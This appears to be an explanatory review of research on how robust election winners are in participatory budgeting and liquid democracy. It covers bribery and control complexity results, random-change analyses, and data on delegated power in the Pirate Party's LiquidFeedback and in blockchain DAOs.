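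They therefore calculated the fewest added approvals that could get a losing project funded, the number that guarantees funding whoever adds them, and the number that gives a 50% chance of funding when random voters add them. They used 551 real elections, in which 3,639 projects lost under Equal Shares completed by Phragmén. For about 10% of these projects, guaranteeing funding took almost twice as many added approvals as the minimum. But when random voters added the approvals, the chance of funding typically rose from almost 0 to almost 100% within a narrow range of added approvals. The 50% figure is therefore a good estimate of how many approvals a project lacked in practice.

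The 2023 "Green Million" vote in Wieliczka, Poland, shows why a single measure isn't enough to describe how close a losing project came to winning. Project 21 needed about 3% more approvals or a 20% lower cost to win. Project 67 needed about 15% more approvals or a 70% lower cost. It had a fair number of supporters, but they had spent almost all their money on more popular projects. Project 18 would have lost even if its supporters had approved nothing else, because they didn't have enough money to pay for it.

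Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control*, removed rival projects without changing the ballots, as if the rivals' proposers had missed the deadline. In 543 real votes, 47% of the losing projects under greedy by approvals could each have been funded by removing at most three well-chosen rivals, compared with 43% under Phragmén, 40% under Equal Shares and 37% under approvals per cost. For most of these projects, removing one rival was enough.

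Random removals distinguish the losing projects better. In the 2019 vote in Ursynów, a district of Warsaw, some projects had almost no chance of funding after three random removals, while others were much closer to being funded. One project had almost no chance under greedy by approvals unless a particular rival was removed. The chance of funding after random removals correlated only moderately (0.29 to 0.56) with the cost cut or the number of extra supporters a project needed, so a project close to funding by one measure can be far from it by another.

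## How is a winner tested against deliberate changes when voters can delegate?

In liquid democracy, people can vote directly or delegate their vote to someone else. The delegate can cast that vote or pass it on, along with their own. Votes travel along chains of delegates until they reach someone who votes directly. An attacker can bribe people to vote differently, as in any election, but can also try to change where delegated votes go.

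Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos (2026), in *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, trace the idea of vote delegation to Lewis Carroll, who proposed in 1884 that candidates could transfer the votes they received to other candidates. Gordon Tullock suggested in 1967 that citizens could vote themselves or name a delegate, and Bryan Ford added chains of delegation in 2002. On the LiquidFeedback platform, people set a default delegate but can still vote directly at any time, which suspends the delegation for that decision (Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues, 2026, *Power in Liquid Democracy*).

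A chain can also form a cycle. If Ana delegates to Ben, Ben to Carla and Carla back to Ana, and none of them votes directly, all three votes are lost. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect such cycles even among rational users. One remedy is to let people name several acceptable delegates so that the system can choose among them to avoid cycles, but this choice can decide who wins.

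### The same preferences, two winners

In *Who won?*, Bentert, Boehmer and colleagues (2022) study this problem using an election graph, which shows the participants (agents) and the alternatives they are voting on. Each agent has an arrow to every agent they would accept as a delegate or, if they vote directly, to the alternative they choose.

A delegation keeps exactly one arrow from each agent and contains no cycles, so every vote reaches exactly one alternative. An agent's voting power is their own vote plus all the votes that reach them.

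Suppose one agent votes for c, a second votes for d, and a third would accept either of them as a delegate. The third agent's vote decides the election two to one, so c wins if the system delegates it to the first agent and d wins if the system delegates it to the second. Everyone's preferences are the same in both cases, so supporters of the losing alternative could reasonably blame the algorithm that chose the delegation.

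### Does an alternative win in every delegation?

Bentert and colleagues call the first problem winner determination. Its two versions are deciding whether an alternative wins in all possible delegations and whether it wins in at least one. They consider the plurality and majority rules. Under majority, any alternative with at least half the votes wins. Ties count as wins under both rules.

Most versions are easy because the number of votes an alternative can get has a minimum and a maximum. The minimum is the number of agents whose arrows can lead only to that alternative, directly or through others. The maximum is the number of agents who have at least one path to it. A computer finds both by following the arrows backward from the alternatives, and for each number, some delegation gives the alternative exactly that many votes.

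In this invented example, 100 agents choose between three alternatives:

| Alternatives the agents can reach | Agents |
|---|---|
| Only c | 45 |
| Only d | 20 |
| Only e | 12 |
| c or d | 14 |
| d or e | 9 |

Alternative c gets between 45 and 59 votes, d between 20 and 43, and e between 12 and 21. Under plurality, c wins in every delegation because its minimum is higher than either rival's maximum. Under majority, c wins in some delegations but not all, because its minimum is below 50 votes and its maximum is above 50.

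Comparing the fewest votes an alternative c can receive with the most each rival d can receive is enough to check whether c always wins under plurality. A single delegation can give c its minimum and d its maximum, because an agent who can reach only c has no path to d.

### Why it is hard to find one favorable delegation

The exception is deciding whether an alternative wins under plurality in at least one delegation, which is NP-hard even with three alternatives. Suppose c can get at most 40 of 100 votes, and the other 60 must go to d or e. Then c can win only if neither rival gets more than 40 of those 60. This would be easy to arrange if each vote could move separately, but a delegate with 25 followers moves 26 votes at once.

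Under majority, the problem doesn't arise, because an alternative with half the votes wins however the rest are divided.

Bentert and colleagues prove the plurality result using a problem they call Equal Power Delegation, which is to decide whether some delegation gives two alternatives the same number of votes. They show that this problem is NP-hard by encoding vertex cover as an election.

Suppose one road connects junctions A and B, and another connects B and C. A camera at a junction can watch every road that meets there, so one camera at B is enough for both roads. The vertex cover problem is to decide whether a given number of cameras can watch every road in a network, and it is NP-hard.

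For this small network and one camera, the election has two alternatives, s and t, and 20 agents:

| Agents | Where their votes can go | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Junction agents | s or t | 3 |
| Followers, four per junction | their junction agent | 12 |
| Road agents | the junction agent at either end of the road | 2 |
| Fixed agents | t | 3 |

An equal split gives each alternative 10 votes. Alternative t has three fixed votes and needs seven more. A junction agent brings five votes, counting its four followers, so t can get exactly seven only from one junction agent and both road agents. The junction agent at B is the only one both road agents can delegate to. An equal split exists because one camera at B can watch both roads.

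To turn this into a plurality problem, Bentert and colleagues add a third alternative, r, with half as many direct voters as there are agents in the first election. In this example, r has 10 votes and s and t share 20, so r is among the winners only if s and t get exactly 10 each.

The problem is hard even if the election graph has no cycles, each agent has at most two options, and no vote needs more than two steps to reach an alternative. Limiting each person to two delegates would therefore not make it easy in general. The problem also stays hard without junction agents who would vote directly for either s or t, which may seem unrealistic, because they can be removed by adding an agent in the middle of each arrow from a junction agent to s or t.

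### Changing the election graph

Winner determination takes the election graph as given. In election bribery, an outsider can add or delete up to k arrows before the system chooses a delegation. The outsider wants a particular alternative to win, again either in all delegations or in at least one. Bentert and colleagues state the problem in this constructive form, but their results also hold for preventing a win.

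The smallest number of changes that would alter the result measures how safe a winner is. If every agent votes directly for c, c is very safe. If everyone else delegates to one agent who votes for c, c still gets every vote, but changing that agent's arrow is enough to alter the result.

The same measure could help to choose between two alternatives that each win in some delegations, by favoring the one that needs fewer changes to win in every delegation. Bentert and colleagues also suggest counting the changes needed to stop each alternative from winning in any delegation, and preferring the one that needs more.

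Election bribery is NP-hard even with only two alternatives, when determining the winner is easy. The proof for the version that requires a win in every delegation uses Clique, the problem of finding a group of people who all know one another.

Suppose people 1, 2 and 3 all know one another, 3 also knows 4, 4 knows 5, and 5 knows 6. Each of the six people has an agent in the election who would vote for either s or t. Each of the six pairs of acquaintances also has an agent, who would delegate to the agent of either person in the pair. The briber can change three arrows and wants s to win in all delegations, so at least 6 of the 12 votes must be certain to go to s.

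At first, none are. If the briber deletes the arrow from a person's agent to t, that agent's vote is certain to go to s. A pair's vote becomes certain only when the votes of both people in it are:

| Arrows to t deleted for | Certain votes from people | Certain votes from pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 4 and 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Three changes are enough only if the three people all know one another, so choosing the right arrows to delete means finding a clique. The number of changes allowed equals the size of the clique, which makes the problem W[1]-hard in that number. An algorithm that is fast whenever few changes are allowed is therefore unlikely to exist.

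The version that requires only one favorable delegation is hard for a similar reason. The briber adds arrows from some people's agents to s. Pairs can then delegate to those agents, but each pair adds only one vote, even if both members' agents have new arrows. If everyone has the same number of acquaintances, the briber therefore gains most by choosing people who don't know one another, and finding a large enough group of mutual strangers is also W[1]-hard.

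When the budget is very small, every version of the problem except plurality with one favorable delegation is still manageable, because a computer can try every set of changes and check the winner each time. Plurality with one favorable delegation is NP-hard even with a budget of zero, because the problem is then the same as determining the winner.

Bentert and colleagues also considered counting the number of agents the briber changes instead of the number of arrows. The hardness results still hold, because in the elections constructed for the proofs, the briber never gains by changing more than one arrow from the same agent.

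### Changing a delegation that is already in place

The third problem, delegation bribery, is whether k agents can make a given alternative win by changing where their votes go after the system has chosen a delegation. Even without a bribe, an agent who learns who will vote on their behalf may disagree with that person on the issue and decide to vote directly.

This problem is easy under both rules. A direct voter has at least as much voting power as each agent further back in the delegation chain, so the most effective changes are always to direct voters. Switching one direct voter leaves the voting power of the others unchanged.

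Under majority, a greedy method takes the direct voters who don't already support the wanted alternative and switches the k with the most voting power to it. If the alternative still has less than half the votes, no other k changes would have been enough.

This method can fail under plurality, where it may be more important to take votes from the leader. Suppose the briber wants r to win with one change:

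| Alternative | Voting power of its direct voters | Total |
|---|---|---|
| r | 6 | 6 |
| s | 5 | 5 |
| t | 4, 4, 4 | 12 |

Switching the agent with voting power 5 gives r 11 votes, but t still has 12. Switching one of the agents with voting power 4 gives r only 10 votes but reduces t to 8, so r wins.

To find the best changes under plurality, Bentert and colleagues use a guess-and-verify method. It tries each number p from 1 up to the number of agents and finds the fewest switches that leave r with at least p votes and every rival with at most p:

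1. For each rival with more than p votes, switch its direct voters to r, starting with the most powerful, until the rival has at most p.
2. If r still has fewer than p votes, switch the most powerful remaining direct voters to r until it has enough.

In the example, one switch is enough for some values of p but not for others:

| p | Switches to reduce rivals | Further switches to raise r | Total |
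|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | two agents of power 4 | none | 2 |
| 8 to 10 | one agent of power 4 | none | 1 |
| 11 | one agent of power 4 | one agent of power 5 | 2 |
| 12 | none | one agent of power 5 and one of power 4 | 2 |

The method returns the smallest total. Its running time grows at most with the square of the number of agents, so it is practical even for large electorates.

Delegation can greatly reduce the number of people a briber has to influence. Suppose a leads b by 600 votes to 400. If everyone votes directly, 100 of a's voters must switch to b to produce a tie. If one of a's direct voters has a voting power of 100, that voter can produce the tie by switching alone.

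That calculation assumes the delegate's followers don't react. On a platform such as LiquidFeedback, followers who notice the switch in time can take their votes back by voting directly. A single switch is therefore most likely to change the winner if it is secret or comes just before the deadline.

### When agents can switch only to delegates they trust

Delegation bribery is easy partly because any agent can switch straight to the alternative the briber wants. D'Angelo, Delfaraz and Gilbert (2021), in *Computation and Bribery of Voting Power in Delegative Simple Games*, study a similar but more restricted problem, where an agent can only vote directly or delegate to someone they had already said they would accept. The briber can change at most k of these choices and wants a particular agent, x, to collect at least a given number of votes.

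This version is NP-complete even when every agent has one vote. Agents who wouldn't accept x as a delegate can support x only through someone else, so the briber also has to recruit intermediaries.

The road network with junctions A, B and C shows why this is difficult. Suppose the three junction agents would accept x as a delegate, and each road agent would accept the junction agents at its two ends. Each road agent has two followers. At first, x, the junction agents and the road agents vote directly. There are 10 agents, and the briber wants x to have 8 votes after three changes.

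Without one of the road agents and its followers, x can get at most 7 votes, so both road agents must delegate to a junction agent, which takes two of the three changes. The last change must make a junction agent delegate to x, and only B can pass on the votes of both road agents. The briber therefore has to solve the same camera problem.

D'Angelo and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a solution with more than about 63% of the largest possible number of votes. But the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of additional votes x needs. If x needs only a few, an algorithm can search for a small tree of supporters, and its running time depends much less on the size of the rest of the electorate.

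### Do more votes always mean more influence?

An agent with more votes can be less safe than one with fewer. D'Angelo and colleagues compare two party leaders, one with 12 votes and the other with 11, including their supporters' votes. If one subleader leaves with their own supporters, the first leader can lose 5 votes and be left with 7, while the second can lose at most 3 and would keep at least 8.

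They also measured each agent's influence with the Banzhaf measure, which is the share of all groups of other agents that reach a required number of votes only if that agent joins. In their version, a delegated vote counts only if everyone along its chain belongs to the group.

Suppose three agents need two votes to pass a proposal. Agent 2 delegates to agent 1, and agent 3 votes directly. Of the four possible groups of the other agents, including the empty group, adding agent 1 turns three from losing to winning. These are agent 2 alone, agent 3 alone, and both together. If agent 3 now delegates to agent 2, agent 1 holds all three votes but turns only two groups into winning ones, because agent 3's vote now counts only if agent 2 is also in the group.

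A briber who adds indirect support to increase an agent's influence could therefore reduce it instead. D'Angelo and colleagues proved that adding direct support never reduces it. But finding the best changes is hard, and for the Banzhaf measure, even approximating the largest possible influence within any factor is NP-hard.

### Redirecting other people's delegations

In *Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy*, Alouf-Heffetz, Inamdar and colleagues (2024) consider an outsider who can redirect delegations to anyone but can't change direct voters' ballots. They note that such attacks are a practical concern because the German Pirate Party and several blockchain projects already use liquid democracy.

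Each redirection has a cost, and the outsider has a limited budget to make a favored candidate the sole winner. Direct voters cast approval ballots. An agent can have several delegates at once, and the system combines the delegates' ballots into one. For example, it may count a candidate as approved if any delegate approves them.

The problem is easy if everyone has at most one delegate and each direct voter approves one candidate. For each rival, a dynamic program finds the cheapest way to redirect one vote from that rival's supporters, two votes, and so on. Redirecting an agent also moves all the votes delegated to that agent, directly or indirectly. For each possible x, the program then combines these results to find the cheapest set of redirections that leaves every rival with at most x votes and the favored candidate with more than x.

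If direct voters can approve several candidates, the problem is NP-complete, even with only one delegate per agent. The difficulty is that redirecting one agent can take votes from several rivals at once. Suppose the outsider can redirect one of these three delegations:

| Agent | Candidates the agent's delegate approves |
|---|---|
| A | x |
| B | x and y |
| C | y |

The three delegates also vote, so x and y have four approvals each. The favored candidate has three, all from direct voters who approve nobody else. Redirecting B to one of those voters gives the favored candidate four approvals and reduces both rivals to three, while redirecting A or C leaves one rival tied with it at four. With more agents and candidates, choosing whom to redirect becomes as hard as choosing where to put cameras.

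Allowing several delegates has the same effect even if each direct voter approves only one candidate. An agent who delegates to a supporter of x and a supporter of y can end up approving both. A follower who delegates only to this agent then also approves both, so redirecting the follower takes an approval from both x and y. The paper leaves open the case of one delegate per agent and at most two approvals per ballot.

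A small budget doesn't make the problem much easier, because the problem is W[2]-hard in the budget and the number of redirections together. This is at least as strong a sign of difficulty as W[1]-hardness. With one delegate per agent, the problem is solvable in polynomial time for any fixed number of direct voters, but the exponent grows quickly with that number.

If, in addition, only one direct voter approves the favored candidate and that voter approves no one else, a faster algorithm finds a solution whose cost is as close to the minimum as desired. All redirected delegations then go to that voter, so the algorithm only has to determine how much of the budget to spend on each group of rival supporters.

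### Adding and removing agents

*The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy* (Alouf-Heffetz, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on the choice of who votes directly. In its model, voting and delegating both have costs, such as the time needed to understand an issue. The system selects direct voters at the lowest possible cost, provided that every other agent has a chain of trusted delegates leading to one of them.

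An attacker tries to give a chosen agent more voting power than anyone else by adding or removing up to k agents, whichever minimum-cost solution the system selects. In a six-agent example, the minimum-cost solution gives all the votes to one agent, and removing that agent makes another the most powerful.

The attacker's problem is NP-hard in general, whether the attacker adds or removes agents. For removal, the proof again uses Clique. Some agents represent pairs of acquaintances and can send their votes to the chosen agent's rivals through either person in the pair, so the attacker must remove both people to block both routes. Removing k people blocks the most pairs if they all know one another. The problem is also hard if the attacker changes possible delegations instead of agents, or wants to stop someone from becoming the most powerful.

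If each agent names at most one acceptable delegate, greedy methods solve all the constructive versions in polynomial time. For example, the method for adding supporters starts with agents who would delegate directly to the chosen agent, then works outward to those who would delegate to them.

Allowing several acceptable delegates can prevent cycles and spread voting power more evenly, but it also makes the smallest number of changes needed for a successful attack much harder to calculate. This could make an attack harder to plan, but it is weak protection because an attacker may need to find only one very powerful delegate.

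An attacker might be able to change the winner without changing anyone's mind, by keeping a popular delegate from voting. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) notes that when a delegate with many followers abstains, all the votes sent to that delegate are lost. It proposes that voters rank several delegates and also submit a backup ballot, which counts if none of those delegates can vote for them. This would protect against attacks that keep a delegate from voting, but not against bribery, because a bribed delegate would still vote and the backup ballots would stay unused.

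## What would random changes do to a winner when votes are delegated?

Bentert and colleagues studied only worst-case changes, but they proposed two counts for future work. The number of delegations in which an alternative wins could help to choose between two alternatives that each win in some delegations. The number of successful briberies would show how robust a winner is to random changes. Nobody seems to have published either count since 2022, although there is research on related questions.

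Chance can affect the result at three points. Agents' preferences may change before the system chooses a delegation, which adds or removes arrows in the election graph. The system may then choose at random among the possible delegations. Finally, agents may change their minds after the system has chosen and vote directly.

### One delegate with 41 votes

Late changes of mind are the easiest to analyze. In this original example, 101 agents choose between c and d, and c leads by 61 votes to 40. In one version, everyone votes directly; in the other, one delegate votes for c on behalf of 40 followers, and everyone else votes directly.

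When everyone votes directly, it takes 11 switches to make d the winner, by 51 votes to 50. In the version with followers, the delegate alone can switch and make d win by 81 votes to 20.

Suppose 5 random agents switch to voting directly for d. If everyone voted directly before, c keeps at least 56 votes and can't lose. In the version with delegation, a follower who switches takes only one vote from c, so c loses only if the delegate is among the 5. The probability of that is 5/101, or about 5%.

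The table shows c's chance of losing after different numbers of random changes. "To d" means every chosen agent votes for d. "Reversed" means each chosen agent votes directly against the alternative their vote supported before.

| Agents chosen | To d, large delegate | To d, all direct | Reversed, large delegate | Reversed, all direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
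| 15 | 32% | 21% | 16% | 2% |
| 20 | 82% | 79% | 23% | 4% |

If all the changes favor d, enough of them will defeat c with or without a large delegate. If the changes go both ways, they mostly cancel out when everyone votes directly. But if c loses a delegate's 41 votes at once, gaining a few single votes can't make up for it.

If there were 10,000 agents and the delegate held the same share of the votes, the worst-case measure would still be one change, but the chance that five random changes include the delegate would fall to 0.05%. This assumes the delegate is no more likely to switch than anyone else, which is doubtful if lobbyists know who the delegate is.

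### How many delegations are there?

To study how the choice of delegation affects the winner, we can start by treating every possible delegation as equally likely. The share of delegations in which an alternative wins then measures how much the result depends on the system's choice. This share isn't the alternative's probability of winning, because a real system may favor some delegations over others. For example, *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) looks for delegations in which no agent has too much voting power.

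If the election graph has no cycles, we can count the possible delegations by multiplying together the number of options each agent has. Suppose Ana votes for c and Ben votes for d. Carla would accept Ana or Ben as a delegate, Dan would accept Ana or Carla, and Eve would accept Carla or Dan. Carla, Dan and Eve have two options each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible delegations.

A vote's chance of reaching c is the average of its options' chances. Carla's vote has a chance of 1/2. Dan's has the average of 1 and 1/2, which is 3/4. Eve's has the average of 1/2 and 3/4, which is 5/8. Together with Ana's own vote, these give c an average of 2.875 of the five votes.

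Cycles complicate the count because they must be excluded. Suppose there are only four agents, Carla would accept Ana or Dan, and Dan would accept Ben or Carla. Carla and Dan can choose in four ways, but in one of them they delegate to each other, so only three delegations are valid.

The matrix-tree theorem lets us count the delegations without listing them. Their number is the determinant of a matrix with a row and a column for each agent. An agent's diagonal entry is their number of options, and the other entries in their row are −1 for each agent they would accept and 0 for everyone else. Ana and Ben have one option each and don't affect the determinant, which leaves the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) for Carla and Dan. The determinant is 2 · 2 − 1 · 1 = 3.

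Averaging still works with cycles, but the averages depend on one another. If x and y are Carla's and Dan's chances of reaching c, then x = (1 + y)/2 and y = x/2, so x is 2/3 and y is 1/3. This follows from the Markov chain tree theorem. *Anonymous and Copy-Robust Delegations for Liquid Democracy* (Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2023) uses the theorem to compute how votes should be shared among delegates.

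Drawing a random delegation also takes more care when cycles are possible. Drawing an option for each agent and starting again whenever a cycle appears can be impractical, because with 100 separate pairs like Carla and Dan, only about three in ten trillion draws would have no cycle.

Wilson's algorithm, a standard method for drawing random spanning trees, avoids this problem:

1. Start at any agent and follow random arrows until the path reaches an alternative.
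2. Whenever the path returns to an agent it has already visited, erase the loop and continue from there.
3. Keep the arrows on the finished path. Then start at an agent who isn't on it, and stop when the new path reaches an alternative or an agent on an earlier path.
4. Repeat until every agent has an arrow.

Every delegation is equally likely to result. A computer can then sample a few hundred delegations to estimate how often an alternative wins, with the same sampling error as for ranked ballots.

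### Why the winning probability is hard to compute

Each vote's chance of reaching c isn't enough to calculate c's chance of winning, because votes can depend on one another. In the five-agent example, Dan's and Eve's votes can both pass through Carla, and c has a majority in 5 of the 8 delegations, or 62.5%. If the votes of Carla, Dan and Eve were independent, with chances of 1/2, 3/4 and 5/8 of reaching c, c's chance of winning would be 69%.

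If agents delegated only to direct voters, the votes would be independent, and Hazon and colleagues' dynamic program could calculate the winning probability. The calculation is also manageable with a few intermediaries: if ten of them have two options each, a computer can run the program for each of the 1,024 combinations of their choices.

The problem is hard with many intermediaries, even for two alternatives under majority rule. The following argument is original. Suppose an even number of agents choose between s and t, and a tie counts as a win.

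1. Count the delegations in which s wins.
2. Add two agents who vote directly for t. The number of delegations stays the same, but s now needs one more vote to win. Count again.
3. Subtract the second count from the first. The result is the number of delegations that split the original votes exactly evenly.

Deciding whether an even split exists is the Equal Power Delegation problem, which is NP-hard. A fast way to count the delegations in which s wins would solve this problem, so counting them is also hard, even though it is easy to decide whether s wins in at least one delegation or in all of them.

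The earlier election with 20 agents, based on three junctions and two roads, has 32 delegations, and s wins in 16 of them. Adding two voters for t reduces this to 15. The delegation that s no longer wins is the even split in which a camera at junction B watches both roads.

The same subtraction shows that the count is #P-hard. Suppose three roads meet at every junction in a larger network. In an even split, each road agent must delegate to a junction that has a camera, so a road with cameras at both ends has two options. The number of such roads is three times the number of cameras minus the number of roads, wherever the cameras are. Every placement that watches the whole network therefore gives the same number of even splits. Dividing the total number of even splits by that number gives the number of placements, which is #P-hard to compute.

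Sampling still gives an estimate, but it can't show whether an alternative that won in none of the samples could ever win. Deciding this is NP-hard under plurality.

### Splitting votes instead of choosing one delegation

A system can also avoid the random choice by splitting each vote among several direct voters. Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin study this for agents who rank their acceptable delegates. A first choice counts as 1, a second choice as 2, and so on. Their rule uses only the delegations with the lowest total and weights them equally. If an agent's vote reaches a particular direct voter in 30% of these delegations, that voter gets 30% of the vote. The number of such delegations can be enormous, but they found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the shares.

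One advantage is that the result doesn't depend on agents' names or on the order in which the system lists them. Another is that an agent and their representatives can't gain combined voting power by having the agent vote directly and copy a representative's vote. Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin proved that a rule can't have both properties and keep the delegation chains consistent with one another if it gives each vote to a single direct voter.

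But splitting can elect an alternative that would lose in most delegations. In another original example with 101 agents, c is certain of 49 votes and d of 42. An agent with nine followers controls the other ten votes. This agent ranks three possible delegates equally, one who supports c and two who support d. Splitting the ten votes equally among the three gives c 52⅓ votes, so c wins. But c wins in only one of the three possible delegations, because d gets all ten votes in the other two.

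### When preferences are random too

*Measuring a Priori Voting Power* (Colley, Delemazure and Gilbert, 2023) makes both the votes and the delegations random. Each agent votes for or against a proposal or delegates to a random acquaintance. In the simplest version, all of an agent's options are equally likely, so an agent with two acquaintances votes for, votes against, delegates to the first or delegates to the second, each with probability 1/4. Votes caught in a delegation cycle count as abstentions. An agent's power is the probability that the agent could change the result.

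Computing this power exactly is #P-hard. In the proof, one agent, s, has so much weight that s's vote decides the election. Another agent, t, can change the result only if s's vote passes through t. The probability of this depends on the number of routes from s to t, and counting them is #P-hard. Colley and colleagues point out that sampling easily gives good estimates.

This model, like the earlier one in which everyone votes by coin flip, assumes no knowledge of what people want. It can show that an agent's place in the network is influential, but not how safe a particular winner is.

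To test a known winner, one could start from the recorded election graph, change a few arrows at random, draw a delegation and see who wins. This would be the closest equivalent to Mallows noise, but no such experiment seems to exist. The choice of noise model would matter here too. If 101 agents name two delegates each, about 200 of the 10,100 possible arrows are in use, so flipping arrows at random would add a new one 98% of the time and rarely remove an existing one. Replacing one named delegate with another would be more realistic.

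### Followers who decide to vote

A delegate's voting power is uncertain if followers can take their votes back, as they can on LiquidFeedback. In *Power in Liquid Democracy*, Grossi and colleagues measure power as the delegate's expected number of votes if each agent delegates with probability p and otherwise votes directly. A vote d steps away from a delegate reaches them with probability p^d. This measure is easy to compute exactly, unlike that of Colley and colleagues.

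If p is at most 50%, a single chain adds less than one vote on average, however long it is. Grossi and Nitsche (2025), in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, give the example of an agent at the end of a chain of 10,000 delegations, who could cast 10,001 votes but can expect to cast only about two. They argue that passing votes on can therefore limit power instead of concentrating it.

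This protection is much weaker when followers delegate directly to the same person. With 10,000 direct followers and p = 50%, the expected number is 5,001.

In the example with 101 agents, the large delegate can expect to cast 21 votes. Suppose the delegate switches to d, and every follower who votes directly supports c. Then c wins only if at least 31 of the 40 followers vote directly, which has about a 0.03% chance of happening if each does so with probability 50%.

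Followers who vote directly may also disagree with their former delegate. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) studied the German Pirate Party's use of LiquidFeedback from 2010 to 2013. Before delegating, users had agreed with their future delegate on 61% of the proposals both had voted on, compared with 51% for two random users. Many votes could therefore change if followers voted for themselves.

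### How concentrated is delegated power?

The Pirate Party data cover 13,836 users and 6,517 proposals. Most users received no delegations, while 38 had more than 100 at some point. Delegations became more unequally distributed over time.

Kling and colleagues found that 84.9% of the results would have been the same without the delegated votes. They also checked whether any user had enough votes to decide a result alone, that is, whether the worst-case robustness was one voter. Powerful users reversed the result in only about a third of the cases where they could have, which Kling and colleagues see as responsible use of power. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* replies that a more balanced distribution could still be desirable. Users who have held back so far may not keep doing so, and Kling and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that they will.

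Power is even more concentrated in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which make decisions through votes recorded on a blockchain, usually with one vote per token. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues examined 52 DAOs in *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026). In the median DAO, the largest delegate held 42% of the delegated voting power, and the ten largest together held 98%. They could compare the delegates' votes with the quorum in 38 DAOs, and in about two-thirds of those, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone.

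*Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports that one delegate held half the delegated power in ENS, which runs a naming system for blockchain addresses. It took 13 delegates to pass half in Compound and 16 in Uniswap, both financial projects.

Unequal token ownership explains part of this, but delegation seems to add to it. According to *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), delegated voting power was more concentrated than direct voting power in every DAO studied except 0x Protocol, which lets holders split their votes among several delegates. Most DAOs don't allow delegates to pass votes on, so the limit that Grossi and Nitsche found for long chains doesn't apply to them.

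Suppose delegates cast all their votes on two alternatives, and a delegate with 42% of the votes supports the winner. If that delegate switches to the other alternative, the winner still wins only if it started with more than 92% of the votes. But if one of 1,000 delegates is chosen at random to switch, the chance of choosing that delegate is 0.1%.

### When delegates don't vote

A delegate can also change the result by not voting. In the example with 101 agents, if the large delegate abstains and the followers do nothing, c loses by 40 votes to 20. If all the followers have submitted backup ballots for c, c wins by 60 to 40.

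A simpler precaution is to let voters rank backup delegates. Brill, Delemazure and colleagues tested this in simulations in *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (2021). According to Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin, one or two backups per voter gave almost everyone a route to a direct voter in many kinds of random network.

*Resilient Liquid Democracy* tested both precautions against random and targeted failures, using the ballots of 222 voters from a participatory budgeting election in Aarau, Switzerland. The researchers assumed that the half of voters with the least expertise would delegate to the 10% with the most, and then made 30% of the delegates fail. The table shows the share of all ballots lost.

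| Design | Random delegates fail | Largest delegates fail |
|---|---|---|
| One delegate per voter | 16.3% | 30.2% |
| Ranked delegates | 10.3% | 20.8% |
| Ranked delegates and a backup ballot | 2.7% | 2.7% |

With backup ballots, only the failed delegates' own ballots are lost, so it no longer matters which delegates fail. In 20 larger elections, the loss from targeted failures fell from 26.4% to 3.0%.

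Losing many ballots didn't necessarily change the outcome much. The researchers compared each pair of projects and checked whether the result matched the one with full participation. When random delegates failed, about 80% to 84% of pairs still matched under all three designs, because the remaining ballots resembled the whole electorate.

The proposed system also encrypts delegations until voting ends, so nobody can see which delegates are popular. In the simulations, the most popular delegate received 14% of first-choice delegations when delegations were secret. When delegations were public and voters strongly favored popular delegates, that share rose to 64%, and the loss from targeted failures with one delegate per voter rose from 30.2% to 50.6%. But nobody has measured how strongly real voters follow popular delegates, so the benefit of secrecy is uncertain.

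The low losses with backup ballots also depend on every delegating voter filling one in, but many people delegate to avoid studying the issue. If only half of delegating voters filled one in, the loss from targeted failures in the 20 larger elections would be about 10%.
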